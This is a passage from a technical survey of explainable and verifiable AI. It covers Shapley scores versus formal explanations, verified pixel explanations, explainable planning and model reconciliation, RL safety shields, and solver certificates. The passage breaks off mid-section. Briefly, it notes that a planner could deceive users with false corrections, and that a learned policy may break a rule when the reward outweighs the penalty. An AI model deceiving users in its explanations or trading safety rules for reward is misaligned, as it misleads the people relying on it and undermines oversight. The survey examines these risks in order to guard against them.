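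These figures make the problem look more frequent than it is. Each function has 16 possible input combinations and is counted if even one of them produces a bad case. An irrelevant input ranked first in 1,664 of about 1.05 million decisions, or 0.16%. The survey also weights every function equally, although trained models may differ greatly from random functions. It proves that exact scores can mislead, but it is poor evidence of how often they do so in practice.

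Part of the dispute is about what "importance" means. When the car stops for a pedestrian and there is no red light, SHAP gives the pedestrian 0.375 and the absent red light −0.125, assuming all four combinations of symbols are equally likely. Under the formal definition, the light is irrelevant because the pedestrian alone is enough to make the car stop. But the absence of a red light makes stopping less likely when nothing else is known, and the negative score reflects that. Many of the cases behind the 99.67% may be this harmless. A score of zero for the input that determines the decision is harder to defend, because an auditor would naturally take it as a reason to stop examining that input.

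Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep the Shapley formula but change what it measures. In their tool, nuSHAP, a set of inputs has a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, the first input then scores 1 and the second 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) describes another approach, which scores each input by how often it occurs in abductive explanations.

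Létoffé and colleagues compared the inputs that nuSHAP and SHAP ranked highest on 11 data sets, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of digits to 0.84 on a small data set about irises. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two rankings, which fairly describes the image results but not the iris results. The comparison also cannot establish which ranking is better, because the two tools measure different things.

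For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could still break it. A fast, exact replacement is unlikely. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every case. Computing any score that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features is at least as hard.

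### Explaining a hybrid system backwards

A neuro-symbolic system gives formal explainability an advantage, because the rules can narrow down which parts of the neural computation need a proof. Paul and colleagues describe systems in which a network labels n separate images and the rules decide from the labels:

```
c = κ_rules( κ_network(x₁), …, κ_network(xₙ) )
```

Their method starts from the decision and first finds an abductive explanation for the symbolic step, which is a set of labels that guarantees the decision under the rules. For each label in that set, it then finds the pixels that guarantee the label. Together, these pixels form the hierarchical explanation. For 000 and 101, the method explains why the network classified the first digit of 000 as 0 and the first digit of 101 as 1, and it ignores the other four images.

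Their larger example is a maze from the game Pacman. The system receives a picture of a 5 × 5 grid containing a player, a flag and eight ghosts, and must find the length of the shortest safe path from the player to the flag. To explain why the path takes at least five steps, the method removes ghosts one at a time and leaves a ghost out of the explanation if removing it doesn't make the shortest path shorter. The explanation always includes the player and the flag. An explanation of why the path takes exactly five steps would also have to include the empty cells that keep a five-step route open.

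The second step uses Marabou, a neural network verifier, to try to prove that no permitted change to the free pixels can alter a label. The network can be very small because it labels one cell or digit at a time. The digit reader had two hidden layers of 10 nodes, and the Pacman network had one layer of 128.

Paul and colleagues tested the method on a laptop in six settings. Two compared binary numbers, three checked whether a string of handwritten digits matched a pattern, and one was the Pacman maze. The rules ran in Scallop. The researchers also trained purely neural networks for the same tasks, but explained those only with SHAP because the networks were too large for Marabou.

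| Method | Average share of input features | Time per Pacman explanation | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with verifier, full | 16% | 8 min 13 s | The decision, for all inputs |
| Hierarchy with verifier, local | 9% | 10 min 4 s | The decision, for inputs within ε |
| Hierarchy with SHAP | 18% | 1 s | The symbolic step only |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid | 7% | 20 h 45 min 32 s | Nothing |
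| SHAP on a purely neural model | 60% | 5 min 14 s | Nothing |

SHAP on the whole hybrid produced the smallest explanations and probably the least useful ones. The pixels it selected were scattered over every input image, including images that the rules did not need. Comparing two explanations by size makes sense only when both are sufficient, and nothing establishes that SHAP's 7% explanations were. In the Pacman task, the hierarchical explanations used only about 18% of the grid cells on average. Paul and colleagues judged the quality of the explanations by looking at examples and did not test them on people.

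The 60% figure is weaker evidence for hybrid systems than it seems. It comes from a different kind of network as well as a different method of explanation, and there are no formal explanations of the neural models to compare it with. The purely neural model was also less accurate on Pacman, scoring 89% on test mazes while the hybrid scored 100%.

Most of the practical benefit seems to come from the symbolic step. When SHAP replaced the verifier inside the hierarchy, the explanations were only slightly larger and took a second instead of eight minutes. An auditor in a hurry could use that version to find the right images and reserve the verifier for disputed cases. The local guarantee may not save time, since it took longer than the full one on Pacman.

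Even proved explanations depend on the order in which the program tests the pixels. If it starts at the top left of an image, it tends to discard the upper pixels and keep those lower down. Paul and colleagues test dark pixels and pixels near the edges first, so the explanation tends to keep the bright strokes of a digit. This makes the pictures easier to understand, but they look sensible partly because of the order the researchers chose. The highlighted pixels are one sufficient set among many, and an auditor should not read them as a map of the pixels the network used.

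### Scaling to larger networks

Each test of whether a pixel can vary requires a call to a verifier, and verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. According to Marques-Silva's summary of progress up to 2022, computing one explanation was fast for decision trees and practical for random forests, but impractical for neural networks. Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved on this for image classifiers, mostly with the local guarantee.

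*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) deals with verifiers that run out of time. Standard methods put a pixel into the explanation whenever the verifier cannot prove that it is safe to vary, so the explanation mixes pixels that matter with pixels the verifier could not resolve. The paper's method sorts pixels into three groups: those that can vary safely, those for which the verifier found a change that alters the label, and those that remain unknown. It also lets the unknown pixels vary in later tests, which makes label-changing examples easier to find.

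The experiment used three images of digits and a network with about 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters. The standard method took about four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels, without finding any change that altered the label. The new method took 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, of which 207 came with a label-changing example and 249 were unknown. Separating these two groups is helpful, but an explanation that covers more than half of the image still leaves an auditor with a lot to interpret.

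Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, reduce the number of tests by releasing many pixels at once. They calculate the most that each pixel could push the network towards another label. If the total for a group of pixels is too small to overturn the current label, the whole group can vary safely. Testing pixels separately and then releasing all those that passed would be unsound, because two inputs can each be dispensable while the pair is not. For example, the car that sees both a pedestrian and a red light would still stop if either one were removed, but not if both were.

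On a network that recognizes traffic signs, this produced explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier method. On a second traffic-sign network, its explanations were somewhat larger than VeriX+'s. The calculation is conservative, so it may keep pixels that an exact verifier would leave out. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on a standard set of small color photographs.

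These networks are still far smaller than a modern language model. De Palma and colleagues add that the methods may need substantial changes to work on text, because words do not vary continuously as pixel values do. So when a language model translates a request for a solver, this kind of guarantee is realistic for the solver's part of the decision but not yet for the translation.

Reasoning about a simpler model takes less computation. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for answering questions about a decision tree, which works by turning each path through the tree into linear constraints. In the paper's example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the heat added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. A user who specifies only that the room is at −10 °C can learn that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.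 Users can also add background knowledge as further constraints, for instance to exclude combinations of inputs that never occur.

These answers apply directly if the tree is the deployed model, but if the tree was trained to imitate a network, they hold for the network only where the two agree. The tool also needs tabular data, so in the car it could work on a table of symbols and actions, where the rules are already readable, but not on the camera frame, where an explanation is harder to get.

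### What the guarantee covers

Paul and colleagues require the neural inputs to be independent, as they are when each grid cell has its own picture, but the car's two symbols come from the same frame. The pixels that guarantee "pedestrian" and those that guarantee "red light" would together still guarantee the decision. The combined set might not be minimal, though, because the pixels that guarantee one symbol could also help to guarantee the other.

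A second assumption is that the network passes a single label for each image to the rules. Many neuro-symbolic systems pass probabilities instead, and the difference can reverse the decision. In the earlier example of three possible hazards, the most likely label is "no hazard" each time, but the combined probability of a hazard is high enough to make the car stop. A method that worked from the labels would explain why the car drove on, even though it stopped. This probably matters little for clean handwritten digits, but networks often produce uncertain scores for images from a car's camera.

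The full guarantee also covers every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of which look like static. An explanation may therefore include some pixels only to rule out meaningless images that would change the label. The local guarantee avoids most such images, but at a small ε it excludes the changes an investigator is likely to care about, such as removing the pedestrian. Both guarantees depend on the verifier being correct, unless it supplies a certificate that an independent checker can confirm.

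Above all, proving that certain pixels guarantee the network's label doesn't show that the label is correct. If the network mistakes a life-size advertisement for a person, a verifier might still prove that the pixels of the printed face and shoulders guarantee the label "pedestrian". The highlighted pixels might help an investigator notice the advertisement, but only if the investigator compares them with what was actually there.

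## The view that an explanation must answer a person's question about the plan

Derivations and abductive explanations do not depend on who wants them or why. Researchers in automated planning start from the person asking, who usually has an alternative in mind. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, preferably at low total cost. It works from a model of the task, which lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. A record of the whole search could include thousands of discarded plans, and though accurate, it would be of little use to a nurse who wants to know why a delivery robot took a longer route.

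Fox, Long and Magazzeni argued in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that rewriting a planner's steps in ordinary language does not explain its decisions. Many planners pick actions that reduce an estimated distance to the goal, but "because it got me closer to the goal" does not answer someone who asks why the system did something. In their view, people who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they think the system has and they lack.

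Fox and colleagues list six questions that an explainable planner should answer. Four concern the plan itself: why it contains an action, why it does not contain a different one, why the planner's choice is better, and why something cannot be done. The other two arise while the plan is running, when a user may ask why the system does or does not have to replan.

### Questions with an implied "rather than"

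The computer scientist Tim Miller concluded from social science research that why-questions are typically contrastive, meaning that the person asking wants to know why one thing happened rather than another. Researchers call the alternative a foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why the foil matters with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question could equally have been why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

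To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive patterns. Half of the 151 asked why an action was in the plan, which the researchers interpreted as asking why it was used "rather than not being used". Almost any why-question would count as contrastive on that reading. The 35 questions about why the plan used one action rather than another are better evidence that people have a specific alternative in mind.

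### Comparing the plan with the user's alternative

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to carry a parcel from a store to a ward. The corridor route has a weight of 8 and a route through a side door has a weight of 5, where lower is better. The robot takes the corridor. A user who believes that the side door is open asks why the robot did not use it. In the robot's model, the door is locked and the key hangs at reception. Fetching the key would add 6 to the side-door route, for a total of 11.

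One technique turns the user's alternative into a constraint. Krarup and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. The user asks why the plan does not go through the side door.
2. A program translates the question into a constraint, here that the plan must use the side door.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model. Every plan for the new model is also a valid plan for the original task.
4. The same planner solves the new model, and the user compares the two plans.

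The new plan fetches the key, goes through the door and costs 11, compared with 8 for the corridor. The step for fetching the key also shows that the door is locked. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) state in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* that such an answer must let the user verify either that the alternative is not a solution or that it is no better than the original.

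The technique doesn't require a model of the user's beliefs. The user and the planner only need to share a vocabulary, so that "side door" refers to the same thing for both. The technique can also show that the user was right, because planners often return a plan that is good but not the best, and adding the user's constraint may lead to a better one.

Comparing a plan with an alternative shows how much worse the alternative is, but not always why. Fox and colleagues give an example with two planetary rovers, in which the first rover collects a rock sample and the whole plan takes 53 time units. When they barred the first rover from taking the sample, the new plan took 63, and the second rover did everything. A user might then ask why the first rover did nothing. When the researchers required it to take part, the new plan had it make a pointless trip, and when they required it to achieve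 some goal other than the rock sample, they got no plan. They found the reasons by examining the problem itself. The first rover could not reach the soil site, and only the second carried a suitable camera.

The hospital robot would face the same difficulty if there were no key. The planner would correctly report that no plan uses the side door, but it would not mention the lock. Fox and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short argument for why something is impossible.

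### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University traces many such questions to a difference between the user's model and the planner's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call an explanation given purely in the planner's own terms a "soliloquy". They propose instead to find the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one available. If π is the robot's plan and U is the user's model, the explanation is:

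```
the smallest set of corrections E such that
    cost of π in (U + E)  =  cost of the cheapest plan in (U + E)
```

Every correction must bring the user's model closer to the robot's. A program lists the facts on which the two models differ, then tries each correction alone in the user's model and computes an optimal plan for the corrected model. If the robot's plan is equally good in that model, the search ends. Otherwise, the program tries combinations of two corrections, then three, and so on.

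Suppose the user is wrong about three facts in the robot's model: the side door is locked, a lift in another wing is out of order, and the battery is at 60%, not 90%. Correcting the belief about the door raises the side-door route from 5 to 11, which makes the corridor the best choice. Correcting either of the other beliefs leaves that route at 5, so the corridor still looks like a mistake. "The side door is locked" is therefore the complete explanation, and the user doesn't need to hear about the lift or the battery.

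The shortest explanation may stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch, but the user doesn't know this. The shortest explanation tells the user only that the arm must be tucked in before a move, which is enough to make the robot's plan look best. If the user later learns that the robot must also crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. A longer explanation avoids this problem by stating both that the robot must crouch before it moves and that tucking in its arm makes it crouch.

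In tests, Chakraborti and colleagues simulated users by deleting parts of the robot's model at random. For block-stacking tasks with ten differences between the user's model and the robot's, the shortest explanations needed only two or three corrections. For delivery tasks with five differences, they needed four or five, so how many corrections can be left out depends heavily on the task. Search time grew quickly with the number of differences. The block-stacking searches took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

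The method makes the demanding assumptions that the system has a formal copy of the user's model and that the user can find the best plan as well as the planner can. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also questions whether the plan has to be optimal. For systems that mix discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case.

An auditor should be wary of this definition because an explanation succeeds if it makes the plan look best, and a false statement can do that too. Falsely telling the user that builders had bricked up the side door would make the corridor look just as sensible. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude such explanations by requiring every correction to match the robot's model, and they note that a planner without this requirement could deceive people. Even with the requirement, an explanation can be false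 if the robot's model is wrong.

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a related kind of explanation that does not need the user's model. The explanation identifies changes to the task that would lead to a plan with the requested course of action. For example, the hospital robot would use the side door if the door were unlocked, or if fetching the key cost less than 3.

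### Reporting which properties conflict

Users often want several things from a plan without knowing which are compatible. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) treats each wish as a plan property, a yes-or-no test on a sequence of actions, and looks for minimal sets of properties that no plan can satisfy together. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) adds minimal corrections, the smallest sets of properties the user could give up to make the rest achievable.

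Suppose that the user wants the hospital robot to deliver the parcel at a cost of at most 9, avoid the corridor, and leave the key at reception. The corridor plan satisfies the first and third wishes. The side-door plan satisfies only the second. There are two minimal conflicts:

- a cost of at most 9, and avoiding the corridor
- avoiding the corridor, and leaving the key at reception

Each correction must remove at least one property from every conflict. The user can therefore either give up avoiding the corridor, which appears in both conflicts, or give up both the cost limit and the wish about the key.

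Different questions need different parts of this result. If the user asks why the plan does not avoid the corridor, the answer is that avoiding it conflicts with the cost limit and, separately, with leaving the key. If the user asks how to avoid the corridor, the answer is to give up both requirements. Neither answer includes the fact that the door is locked. A user who believes it is open needs to be told this first, because otherwise they have no reason to accept that the conflicts exist.

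The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of properties. Fouilhé and colleagues' family-scheduling task, with 19 goals, had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. No one would read them all, so the system has to select or summarize them, and that choice affects what the user learns.

### What remains when parts of the system are learned

All three techniques come from systems in which people wrote the planning model and an algorithm searched it. A neuro-symbolic system may learn some of these parts, and each technique then supports a narrower claim:

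| Learned part | Comparing alternatives | Correcting the user's model | Reporting conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as the door's state | The alternative is worse if the door is as the classifier reported | The user and the system disagree about the door, and either may be wrong | The conflicts hold if the door is as reported |
| Policy that chooses actions | The alternative does worse in a simulator or task model | The action is best in a separate task model, which the policy may not follow | The conflicts hold, because they concern the task and not the policy |
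| Planning model, if a language model wrote it | The alternative is worse in the model as written | The user's picture differs from the written model, which may contain the error | The conflicts hold in the model as written |

### A door that a classifier reports as locked

Suppose an image classifier gives a probability of 0.7 that the side door is locked. Many systems turn such a score into a plain fact before they plan. In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis describe robots that turn information from images into a logical statement if its probability is high enough. They warn that a low threshold can lead to wrong inferences, although the robots can withdraw these when new observations contradict them.

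If the door is really open, the comparison of 11 with 8 is a correct calculation from a false premise. Model reconciliation does more harm, because it replaces the user's true belief with the robot's mistake. The user's question was the best available evidence that the classifier had failed, and a system that only corrects users would ignore it.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the robot and its user correct each other. Their wheelchair-mounted robot has no formal model of its user. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model searches the robot's records for a likely misunderstanding. It checks whether the object is in the robot's database, whether the action is possible after all, whether the robot has detected the object in the current scene, and whether an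 unmet precondition blocks the action. If the robot reports that a microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the system overwrites the recorded state. The same exchange would work for the side door, but it would make the user the final authority on the door, so an auditor would need a log of what the user changed. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also assumes that neither side fully understands the task.

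Some planners use the probability itself, which changes the explanation. Suppose that if the robot tries the door and finds it locked, it has to walk back and take the corridor, for a total cost of 12. With a 0.7 chance that the door is locked, trying it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.9, which is still more than the corridor's 8. The robot then takes the corridor because the door is too likely to be locked to be worth trying. Trying the door would be better if the probability fell below about 0.43, so an auditor can work out how large an error in the classifier would have changed the decision.

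### Sridharan's robots

*Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a robot that combines answer set programming with deep learning. The robot arranges objects on a table and judges whether stacks are stable and whether one object hides another. It first applies logical rules. When the rules give no answer, or a wrong one on a training image, the system selects the relevant part of the image and trains a neural network on it. It also builds decision trees from the same images and extracts new rules from the trees, for example that an object on an irregular surface is unstable.

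The robot can describe its plan and answer three kinds of why-question. Suppose it picked up a blue block and then an orange one. To explain the first action, the program looks through the later actions and finds one that a rule would have prevented. The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another, and the orange block was below the blue one until the robot picked up the blue one. The robot therefore replies that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue block.

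To explain why the robot did not take an action, the program looks for a rule that forbade it. For example, the robot did not put the blue block on a tennis ball because the ball has an irregular surface. To explain a belief, the program traces the supporting rules backwards, much as MYCIN's HOW command did. One trace ends with "Because I observed the red cube below the blue cube". That observation came from a vision system, as did the car's score for "pedestrian".

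In the hospital example, this method would identify the lock directly, without replanning or a model of the user. It would be less useful if the user asked why the robot did not fetch the key. No rule forbids fetching it. The robot did not do so because of the plan's cost, which only a comparison of plans would show.

Sridharan tested how learning affects explanation by removing five rules from the robot's knowledge and letting it learn them again. For questions about why the robot took an action in real scenes, relearning raised precision, the share of facts in the robot's answers that belonged there, from 76.3% to 95.3%. Recall, the share of expected facts that the answers included, rose from 66.8% to 95.3%. The designer wrote the reference answers, and no study participants judged the explanations. The results are good evidence that the robot recovered missing rules and used them in its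 answers, but they do not measure how often its vision system supplied a false fact.

### When a neural network chooses the actions

A neural policy has no planner to rerun, but an investigator can use a simulator to force the alternative action, let the policy continue from there, and compare the outcomes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence, most of them by the rewards obtained. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model sets up such simulations from a user's question. It can hold the alternative action for a period, or write and run code for an entirely different policy.

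These comparisons can justify a choice without explaining it. If a neural policy controls the hospital robot, a simulation may confirm that the side door is locked and the corridor is faster. But the policy may have learned to take the corridor every time, whether or not the door is locked. Model reconciliation has the same weakness, since "the side door is locked" may be true and make the corridor the best route even if the lock didn't influence the network.

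Finding out what the policy depended on requires testing the policy itself. One approach searches for a similar situation in which the policy would act differently, but according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied it only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, extend abductive explanations from one decision to a sequence, so that a few facts about the starting situation guarantee the policy's next n actions. In their example, a driver named Yvette has neither cash nor a toll pass. The policy sends her to a cash machine, then to the toll gate, then to her destination. The method drops facts one at a time, as it would for a single decision, but checks every action in the sequence:

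- Without "it is Friday", every action stays the same, so the fact is irrelevant.
- Without "it is sunny", she still drives to the cash machine. Once there, however, the policy would have her buy a pass online if it were raining. The fact has to stay in the explanation.

An auditor who sees the weather in this explanation has a reason to question the policy. If the hospital robot's explanation left out the door, it would prove that, given the facts it lists, the policy would have taken the corridor even if the door had been open. The decision would then not have depended on the lock, even though the statement about it was true and persuasive.

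Checking the whole sequence at once would require a copy of the network for every action. Selvey and colleagues prove that they can instead check each action separately, using the planning model to work out which facts are still known after each step. This was 5 to 10 times faster than checking them together. In tasks where a robot moves balls between two rooms, most explanations contained about a quarter of the input facts. The problems were small, and the researchers had to limit a sliding-tile puzzle to a 2 × 2 grid because they could not train networks for larger grids that were compact enough for the solver. The method also needs a symbolic model of what each action does and assumes that actions have predictable effects.

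A language model can also serve as the planner. Fouilhé and colleagues leave planning to a conventional algorithm because earlier research found language models unreliable at it, but that evidence is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created tasks, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. A validation program checked the plans.

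Such a validator can confirm that a route reaches the ward, but not that it is the best route. A language model's failure to find a route through the side door does not prove that none exists. Claims that a plan is the best, or that two properties conflict, still need an algorithm that can rule out every other plan.

### When a language model writes the model or the explanation

People increasingly use language models to write the planning model from a description in ordinary language. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) favors this over having language models plan directly, but lists a research question: how to make these models match what people want. If a language model wrongly adds a rule that robots may not use the side door, the planner will correctly find that the corridor is best under that rule. Model reconciliation would then present the invented rule to the user as a correction.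 A user who knows the building may object on seeing the rule, which a comparison of plan costs alone might hide.

In the system that Fouilhé and colleagues built, one language model translates the user's question into a formal query, a separate program computes the conflicts and corrections, and another language model puts the answer into words. The researchers checked 100 questions from a study with 131 participants and found that the system had translated 91 correctly. Most of the errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or an answer produced without the formal program. The researchers did not measure whether the worded answers matched the formal results.

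That last step should be checked separately, because a small change in wording can make an answer wrong. To avoid the corridor, the user of the hospital robot must give up both the cost limit and the wish to leave the key at reception. A summary with "or" in place of "and" would read just as well but would be wrong. A fixed template avoids this risk but produces stiffer prose. A system that uses a language model can store the formal answer next to the wording so that an auditor can compare them.

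*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that uses language models to write the planning problem and to explain the plan that a conventional planner produces. Its readers may be robotics experts, finance staff or people with no technical background. COMPASS estimates each reader's attention and understanding and adjusts the explanation's tone, structure and level of detail. The researchers tried this approach with 32 participants. Experts can review the planning problem before the planner runs. This review matters more than it would with a hand-written model, because every version of the explanation, however well it suits its reader, starts from the same generated problem and can repeat its mistakes.

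## The view that decisions should be checked against rules first

An explanation usually reaches an auditor after the decision, too late to prevent harm. People who put checking first would rather build a component that stops a self-driving car before it hits a pedestrian. Their argument also applies to past decisions. If an independent check shows that an action met its specification, the whole formal statement of what the system must do, then the network's reasons for choosing that action matter less. For example, if a car kept a safe distance from everyone, its passenger has little need to know why the network preferred the left lane.

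Checking decisions against rules is most attractive where networks are hardest to explain. Verified explanations of image classifiers can take hours to compute and cover half the image, whereas comparing the decision "drive on" with the label "pedestrian" takes one step. The comparison doesn't depend on how the network works, so developers can retrain the network and keep the checker. Marra and colleagues partly agree, writing that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough, but still help people diagnose failures, improve systems and decide when to rely on them. A log of passed checks gives an engineer little help in finding out why a system failed.

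### Encouraging and enforcing compliance

A system trained with penalties for breaking rules can still break one when the expected reward is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose developers give a car 1 point for passing a parked van without slowing down and take away 50 points for a collision. If driving on carries a 1% chance of a collision, the expected penalty is 0.5 points, so the car still gains half a point on average. A penalty of 200 points would reverse the result. But the network learns the chance of a collision only from examples, and it may underestimate that chance on a street unlike those in its training data.

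A check at decision time applies regardless of the reward. If the limit on collision risk is 0.1%, the checker blocks any decision to keep driving that would exceed it, however large the reward. Marra and colleagues note that such a check can also restrict or repair a proposed action, for instance by lowering the speed to the legal limit. Some systems for regulated industries build the rules into a process model, so that a forbidden step is never available.

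A penalty and a checker work well together. The penalty can teach the network to propose mostly acceptable actions, and the checker can catch the unacceptable ones. A checker can also operate during training, when a system that learns by trial and error would otherwise have to learn from some accidents it caused.

Enforcement is riskier when the rule is bad. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system perform worse. A network trained with a penalty for crossing a solid line may still learn to cross one to get around a fallen tree, because the training examples outweigh the penalty. A car with a strict checker would wait behind the tree until someone changed the rule.

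### How a shield computes risk

A shield blocks actions whose computed risk of breaking a safety requirement is too high. It usually guards a policy that a network learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). To build a shield, developers need a model of the environment called a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. They also choose a safety requirement, a number of steps h to look ahead, and a risk threshold ε.

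Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

```
risk(s, a, h)  =  sum over next states s′ of   P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

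allow action a in state s  if   risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε
```

Suppose the car is approaching a parked van. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1 chance that a pedestrian steps out, and even the best braking would then leave a 0.5 chance of a collision. If no one steps out, there is no risk. The risk of keeping speed is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05, so a shield with ε = 0.01 blocks it. If the car slows down first, the chance of a collision when a pedestrian steps out might be only 0.04. The risk of slowing down is then 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, so the shield allows it.

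A program can compute these values by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, a state that breaks the requirement has a risk of 1 and every other state has a risk of 0. The program applies the formula to find each action's risk with one step left, gives each state the risk of its safest action, and repeats this for two steps, three steps and so on. Developers can do this once, before the car drives, and store the results in a table.

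Rieder and colleagues sort states into four categories. In a safe state, the risk of every action is within the threshold. In a critical state, only some actions are within it. In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the threshold, but no violation has happened yet. In an unsafe state, the violation has happened. When a state is dangerous, their shield falls back to allowing only the least risky action. For example, if the pedestrian has already stepped out, braking might carry a risk of 0.5 and swerving 0.7. The shield would then allow braking, even though its risk is 50 times the threshold. An auditor therefore needs to know the computed risk of an action as well as whether the shield allowed it.

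The threshold limits the risk of each action but not the total risk of the journey. The formula assumes that the car will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but the learned policy may take another risk at the next step. Suppose that driving close to parked cars carries a 0.01 chance of a collision at each step, and that the car could always avoid further risk by moving away. A shield with ε = 0.01 would allow the car to stay close at every step. Over 100 steps, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Setting ε = 0 prevents this accumulation, but a car allowed no risk may be unable to pass the van.

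*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if the risk is too high, perhaps with a fixed action such as braking, or with the permitted action that the policy rates highest. A post-shield is more informative for an audit, because its log can show that the network chose to keep its speed and the shield made it slow down. With a pre-shield, the network never proposes a forbidden action, so the log may not show that it would have chosen one.

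### What certificates allow others to confirm

A shield's table comes from the developer's software, and an outside auditor may not want to take it on trust. A certificate addresses this problem by providing a record that an independent checker can use to confirm a solver's result without repeating the search. The checker can be small enough for people to inspect, even if the solver is a large program that uses many shortcuts.

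When a solver finds a solution, the certificate is that solution, called a satisfying assignment. The checker substitutes its values into the constraints and confirms that they all hold. When no solution exists, the solver has to supply a proof. Suppose the constraints are that a pedestrian is ahead, that the car drives on, and that the car must not drive on if a pedestrian is ahead. The first and third imply that the car does not drive on, which contradicts the second. The checker only needs to confirm those two steps. Proofs for large problems can contain millions of steps, and unlike a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a proof need not show which few constraints caused the conflict.

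The checker tests a plan by simulating its actions in order. If the hospital robot plans to fetch the key, unlock the side door and walk through, the checker confirms that each action is possible at that point in the plan and that the robot ends up at the ward.

Proofs about neural networks usually work with ranges of values. For example, a tiny network might compute a braking force of 3 − 2 × max(0, d − 1), where d is the distance to an obstacle in tens of metres. For any d from 0 to 2, the "max" term lies between 0 and 1, so the force lies between 1 and 3 and the car always brakes. In a larger network, a verifier may have to consider separately the cases where each such term is zero or positive, so the number of cases can double with every term. A certificate that the claim holds then needs a proof for each case. To show that a claim is false, it is enough to give one input that violates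 it, which anyone can check by running the network.

| Certificate | What a third party can confirm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment | The values meet every constraint | Whether a better solution exists |
| Proof that no solution exists | No values meet all the constraints | A reason that a person could easily follow |
| Validated plan | Each action is possible in the model, and the plan reaches the goal | Whether a cheaper plan exists, and whether the model matches the building |
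| Proof about a network's outputs | The outputs stay within limits for every input in a stated range | Inputs outside the range, and often rounding errors in the deployed network |

All four also leave open whether the specified constraints, goal or limits are the right ones. A system may have a certificate for each part without having one for the whole. Marra and colleagues say that when guarantees about networks, solvers and the surrounding software extend to the complete system is an open research problem. Where full certification is infeasible, they suggest bounds on probabilities, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions.

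### When the check is hard to understand

Rieder and colleagues object that ordinary shields can be as opaque as the models they check. These shields are typically large tables of states and permitted actions, and the table for one of the researchers' highway tasks has 232,216 entries. A driver who asks why the shield stopped the car from keeping its speed could find the relevant entry, but it would only list the permitted actions.

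Their solution is to explain the shield with three levels of trees. The first two levels are decision trees, in which the reader answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state and arrives at a label. They illustrate the method with a car at position 3 and an object at position 7:

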